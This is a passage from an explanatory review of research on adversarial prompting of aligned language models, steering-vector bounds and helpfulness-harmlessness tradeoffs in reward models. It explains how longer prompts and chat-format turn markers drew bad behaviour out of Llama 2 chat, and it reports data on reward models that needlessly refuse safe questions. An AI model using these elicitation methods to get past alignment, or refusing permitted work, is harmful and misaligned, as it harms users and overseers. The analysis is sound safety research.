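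They then fed the chat model texts written by an ill-behaved stand-in and classified each response by hand from its first sentence. After one sentence of prompting, all the responses were good. As the prompts grew longer, the share of good responses fell along roughly the S-shaped curve that the theory predicts. The divergence between the stand-in and the chat model also fell. A straight line fitted to the first three sentences gave a predicted turning point, (1/β)·ln(1/α), of 3 sentences, close to the length at which the model's behaviour actually changed. Adding Llama's default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

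So the method in the proof can work on a real aligned model, even with an imperfect stand-in. The evidence that the model is a mixture of the assumed kind is much weaker. In such a mixture, the model gives every text at least α times the probability that P_bad gives it. The divergence of P_bad from the whole model, summed over a text's sentences, therefore cannot exceed ln(1/α).

The first experiment measured a difference of at least 20 nats per sentence between the ill-behaved stand-in and the chat model. At that rate, ten sentences would require α to be below e^−200, so for practical purposes the chat model did not contain that stand-in. It also continued to behave well when given the stand-in's texts. The second experiment used a stand-in trained on text with the chat format's turn markers between statements, and the chat model behaved badly only when given that stand-in's texts. The researchers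 chose the formats because they wanted one case in which the chat model kept behaving well and one in which it did not. Whether bad text brought out bad behaviour therefore depended heavily on the text's format, which the theory leaves inside its unknown components.

Wolf and colleagues take the fitted line's starting value as an estimate of ln(1/α). But the line falls to zero in three equal steps, so its divergences add up to twice its starting value. In a true mixture, α could therefore be at most the square of the value they estimated for it. They warn that the fitted values are approximate. The match at 3 sentences is best taken as describing this experiment, not as measuring the model's components.

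### Whether RLHF makes bad behaviour easier to single out

Wolf and colleagues repeated the second experiment on the pretrained Llama 2 13B, which had not been through RLHF. Bad responses appeared after a single sentence and increased more gradually. The fitted slope β was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. This suggested that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer (a smaller α) but also more distinct from the model's other behaviour (a larger β).

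Wolf and colleagues had already conjectured this in April 2023. RLHF raises the probability of desired sentences and lowers that of undesired ones, so they expected it to sharpen the model's internal distinction between the two. If training makes the well-behaved component ten times less likely to write a given bad sentence, and the ill-behaved component's probabilities don't change, that sentence becomes ten times stronger evidence for the ill-behaved component, a gain of 2.3 nats.

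The two effects change the required prompt length in opposite directions. If we ignore the terms for ε, that length is ln(1/α)/β. Cutting α from 1% to one in a million through RLHF triples ln(1/α), so the aligned model needs a shorter prompt than the original if β more than triples. If β rose fivefold, the prompt would be 40% shorter. An aligned model could therefore behave better in ordinary use and still be easier to attack.

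The evidence for this is thin because it comes from two behaviours in one pair of models. The pretrained model also received plain text, while the chat model received text with turn markers. Since formatting determined whether the chat model could be prompted into bad behaviour at all, it may also account for much of the difference in β. The fitted slopes measure how the stand-in diverges from the whole model, not from its well-behaved component. The pretrained model was also easier to push into bad behaviour in this test, so the experiment provides no evidence that RLHF made things worse overall.

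Wolf and colleagues suggest that the conjecture may explain a 2022 finding by Perez and others that some undesired behaviours become more common with more RLHF. But that finding did not involve adversarial prompts, and without them a smaller α should make bad behaviour rarer. A larger β affects only how quickly a prompt can bring the behaviour back. The 2022 finding fits better with training that rewarded those behaviours by mistake.

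## What steering a model gains in alignment and costs in helpfulness

The theorem about prompts covers only frozen models. It may not apply to steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it is answering. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024), Wolf, Wies and colleagues derived bounds on how much steering improves behaviour and on how much it damages the model's ability to answer ordinary questions.

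### How steering works

A developer starts with pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest, such as a polite and a rude reply to the same message. The developer runs the model on both, records its activations at each chosen layer, and subtracts one set from the other. Averaging these differences over many pairs gives a direction that runs from bad to good behaviour. Wolf and colleagues instead took the direction along which the differences were largest (the first principal component), using 128 pairs. The developer scales this direction, v, to length 1 and adds r·v to the activations at each chosen layer whenever the model runs. The size of r sets the strength of the steering, and a negative r pushes towards the bad behaviour.

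Steering leaves the weights unchanged but changes the language model's distribution. The frozen-model theorem describes how a prompt reweights the components of one fixed distribution, so it does not cover the change from one distribution to another. It may still apply to a model steered at a fixed strength, because adding the same vector every time is equivalent to changing a constant inside the network, which produces another fixed model. If the new distribution still contains an ill-behaved component of the required kind, a prompt can bring it out. To avoid the theorem's limit, steering must remove that component, or the developer must be able to raise the steering strength r when an attack arrives.

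### The alignment bound

In its last step, a transformer scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the final activation vector with that token's own vector, u. It then exponentiates the scores and rescales the results into probabilities that add up to 1. If steering changes the final activation vector by δ, it multiplies each token's exponentiated score by e^(δ·u).

Theorem 1 of the steering paper treats an answer as a single token that is either good (+1) or bad (−1), and makes two assumptions:

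- The length of δ is λr, for some constant λ.
- Along the direction of δ, every good answer to the query lies at least Δ further than every bad one.

With B₀ for the behaviour expectation before steering, the theorem states that the behaviour expectation afterwards is at least

tanh(Δλ·r + arctanh B₀).

Suppose B₀ is −0.5, or one good answer for every three bad ones, and Δλ is 1. The formula gives 0.42 at r = 1 and 0.96 at r = 2.5. However, the proof in the appendix supports only half of the first term, Δλ·r/2, which matches a calculation from the odds. Under the two assumptions, steering multiplies the odds of a good answer by at least e^(Δλr). At r = 1, the odds rise from 1:3 to about 0.9:1, for a behaviour expectation of −0.05. At r = 2.5, they reach 4.1:1, or 0.60. Correcting the error keeps the shape of the curve but doubles the steering strength needed for a given guarantee.

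The corrected bound still approaches +1 as r grows. Wolf and colleagues conclude that strong enough steering produces an aligned response to any adversarial prompt, which they contrast with defences that rely on prompts. But the strength needed depends on the attack. If a prompt reduces good answers to 1 in 100, r = 2.5 guarantees a behaviour expectation of only −0.78.

Longer answers also need stronger steering. For an answer of N tokens, an appendix guarantees a behaviour expectation above 1 − 2ε once r exceeds

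(1/Δλ)·(ln(N/ε) + ln((1 − B₀)/(1 + B₀))).

With 100 tokens, ε = 0.05 and the same starting values, the result is 8.7. This version requires classing each token as good or bad on its own, but most words in a harmful answer are harmless in isolation.

### Whether steering separates good answers from bad

The contrast texts give a direction in the middle layers that separates two kinds of text. But the theorem requires the change that reaches the final layer to separate the possible answers to the query, even when the query is adversarial and unlike any of the contrast texts.

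Wolf and colleagues checked this on three harmful instructions for each of two Llama models, none of them adversarial prompts. They measured the distance between the average good token and the average bad one, but the theorem requires the smallest gap between any good token and any bad one. They also chose the 40 most likely tokens with steering and the 40 most likely without it. Steering favours tokens that lie along its direction, so this choice makes a gap likely from the start.

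Another appendix allows some bad answers to lie on the good side if they are improbable before steering. The guarantee then holds only up to a maximum value of r, because strong steering amplifies those bad answers too. Guaranteeing an aligned response to any attack requires raising r without limit, so it requires perfect separation of good and bad answers.

Later work suggests that developers should not assume separation. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the contrast activations were and how well steering worked. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures reliability by the share of "anti-steerable" inputs, on which the separation assumption is false because steering makes the desired answer less likely relative to the undesired one.

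### The helpfulness bound

Helpfulness here means the probability that the model answers a query correctly. Theorem 2 covers queries unrelated to the steered behaviour, such as a question about international law put to a model steered away from racism. There is no obvious reason why the steering vector would favour the right answer or the wrong ones, so the theorem treats its effect on each likely answer as random noise.

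More precisely, take the T most likely tokens, which together have probability 1 − ε. The theorem assumes that their positions along the direction of δ are random draws with standard deviation σ. If P₀ is the helpfulness without steering, then with probability 1 − 2/T the steered model's helpfulness is at most

P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·α·(1 − ε)·(1 + ½(λσβ)²·r²)).

The symbols α and β have different meanings here than in the frozen-model theorem. Steering favours some wrong answers over the right one and disfavours the rest. Here α is the share of the wrong answers' probability that belongs to the group with less total probability, so it cannot exceed 0.5. β is the smaller of the two groups' average distances from the right answer, measured in units of σ.

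As r grows, the probability of the favoured wrong answers increases exponentially relative to that of the right one. The proof replaces the exponential e^x with the smaller quantity 1 + x²/2, which produces the r² term. The bound fails if the right answer is at either end of the row, with no wrong answers on one side. With four options, this happens half the time. For an answer of N tokens, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2N/T, so with T = 10 there is no guarantee for answers of five tokens or more.

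Suppose P₀ is 0.9 and λσβ is 0.5. If α could be 1 and ε were 0, the bound would start at 0.9 and fall to 0.83 at r = 2.5 and 0.40 at r = 10. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, which are possible values, it starts at 0.95 and drops below 0.9 only when r passes about 3.1, so the theorem does not prove any loss for weaker steering. At r = 8.7, the strength needed for the 100-token guarantee above, the bound is 0.66.

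The paper's claim that weak steering does little harm, because helpfulness falls with the square of the steering strength r, needs a different argument. On a single question, weak steering can raise or lower helpfulness by an amount roughly proportional to r. Averaging over many questions cancels most of this effect. For example, suppose a model answers each of a set of two-option questions correctly 90% of the time. If steering raises the log-odds of the right answer by 0.5 on half of the questions and lowers them by 0.5 on the other half, average accuracy falls to 89.1%. If the shift is 1, it falls to 86.4%. Doubling the shift roughly quadruples the loss, but only because steering is as likely to favor the right answer as the wrong one.

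In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that, for an idealised model that has learned its training data perfectly, the loss grows quadratically with steering strength when the strength is near zero. No small change can improve such a model's predictions, so the loss has no linear term. In real language models, they found the same U shape near zero in prediction error on a million tokens of web text, and the error levelled off at high strengths. They also proved that a steered transformer's output stops depending on its prompt as steering strength grows without bound. This agrees with a corollary by Wolf and colleagues that strong steering reduces average accuracy on questions with N options to at most 1/N, the rate of guessing.

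### Tests on Llama models

Wolf and colleagues steered the pretrained Llama 2 13B towards refusing harmful instructions and disagreeing with racist statements, and steered its chat version in the opposite directions. The behaviour score was the share of responses showing the target behaviour minus the share showing its opposite, over 100 instructions or statements. In every case r = 2.5 was enough to turn the score from negative to positive. They also ran tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

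The scores followed curves much like the tanh in the theorem, but this is weak evidence for the formula. For harmful instructions, the researchers always took the model's most likely response, so each instruction switched abruptly from one behaviour to the other. The smooth curve shows how widely the switching points varied among the 100 instructions.

Fitting the published formula to the curves gave values of Δλ between 0.5 and 3, or 1 to 6 once the formula's missing factor of one half is restored. Measuring this separation directly gave only 0.1 to 0.4. The researchers attribute the difference to the range of r, because their direct estimate covers all of it while most of the change in behaviour happens in a narrower part. The lower bound can still be correct with the directly measured values, but it is too loose to explain the size of the effect. With Δλ at 0.4, it guarantees only that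 a score of −0.5 rises to at least −0.05 by r = 2.5.

To measure the loss of helpfulness, the researchers gave the steered models questions on international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The probability of the right answer peaked near r = 0 and fell roughly as a parabola on either side. They described the loss at r = 2.5 as modest. The chat model's scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, followed a similar curve. The fitted values of λσβ were 0.33 to 0.66 and the direct estimates were 0.1 to 0.4, a much closer match than for Δλ.

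They also examined the noise by comparing the score changes of the ten most likely tokens on each question with the score change of the right answer. Pooled over many questions, the differences were roughly normally distributed, and their spread grew in proportion to r. This supports the random-noise assumption for factual questions.

### Side effects that are not random

Steering can change a model's other behaviour while leaving its factual knowledge intact. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features, which are directions that an automated method finds in a model's activations and links to recognisable concepts. MMLU accuracy changed little for steering factors between −5 and 5 (which are not on the same scale as r) and fell sharply outside that range. Within that range, raising a feature for awareness of gender bias increased the model's gender-bias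 score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views shifted the model's answers about immigration by 21.6%, while one for immigration itself shifted them by only 3.9%. However, two features for neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested with little loss of accuracy.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that such side effects are common in a much broader study, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, which covered 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Only 47 to 52 of the behaviours responded to steering as intended. Steering one of these changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation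 in side effects.

These consistent effects do not cancel out as random noise would. Ong and colleagues found that the side effects grew almost linearly with steering strength. For these behaviours, weak steering lacks the advantage that the theorems suggest, because the unwanted changes are proportional to r, just like the intended one. But their regularity makes the side effects easier to anticipate. Using only the unsteered model, the researchers correctly predicted in 68–78% of cases whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken the other behaviour.

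Some of the damage may come from the way the vector is added. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that plain vector addition lowered Gemma 2 9B's performance by 10–20% at a steering success rate of 30–40%. Their own method, which keeps the activation vector's length fixed and avoids directions the model uses heavily, was up to 20% more accurate than plain addition at the same success rate. A simpler method that only keeps the length fixed did almost as well, averaging 71.9% accuracy on Gemma against 72.2%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the length, which the plain addition used by Wolf and colleagues does not do.

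### Reward and distance from the original model

Other research on this tradeoff measures how far training moves a model instead of how many questions it answers correctly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the largest gain in reward possible for a given KL divergence from the original model.

They considered training that maximises the average reward minus τ times this divergence. The best possible result multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/τ) and then rescales. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, and comparing its average under the two models, gives

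gain in reward = τ·(KL(new‖old) + KL(old‖new)).

Suppose the original model is a fair coin and heads earns a reward of 1. With τ = 0.455, the best result is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The two divergences are 0.37 and 0.51, and τ times their sum is 0.40, which equals the rise in average reward from 0.5 to 0.9. When τ is large, so that training changes the model only slightly, the gain is proportional to 1/τ and the divergence to 1/τ². Wolf and colleagues describe the same contrast for steering, between a linear gain in alignment and a quadratic loss in helpfulness.

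In tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-n sampling came close to the theoretical limit at every distance. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, fell well short of it, which means that much of the distance they add is avoidable. But this distance, measured as KL divergence, is only a rough guide to helpfulness because it counts harmless changes in wording as well as lost abilities. The reward may also be wrong, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that errors in it do more damage as τ gets smaller.

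### Helpfulness and harmlessness in reward models

Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict in the reward models used in RLHF. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on people's preferences about helpfulness, harmlessness or both. They count a response as helpful if people prefer it, whereas the steering paper measures helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer.

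Training models on both helpfulness and harmlessness reduced needless refusals but also weakened protection against dangerous requests. These models preferred to refuse a dangerous request 42% of the time, compared with 96% for models trained only on harmlessness. They recognised that a safe question deserved an answer 64% of the time, compared with 6% for the harmlessness-only models.

The researchers looked for the source of the conflict by identifying the neurons most active for each goal. About half of the neurons in the combined set were important for both goals, compared with 30% expected by chance. Disabling these shared neurons in the mixed models reduced accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Disabling the neurons specific to one goal reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

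They then copied the shared neurons' activations from the single-goal models into the mixed ones. On harmlessness tasks, activations from the helpful and harmless models tended to push accuracy in opposite directions. This pattern was almost absent on helpfulness tasks, where the average agreement was −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. The evidence that the two goals compete for the same neurons therefore comes mainly from the harmlessness tasks.
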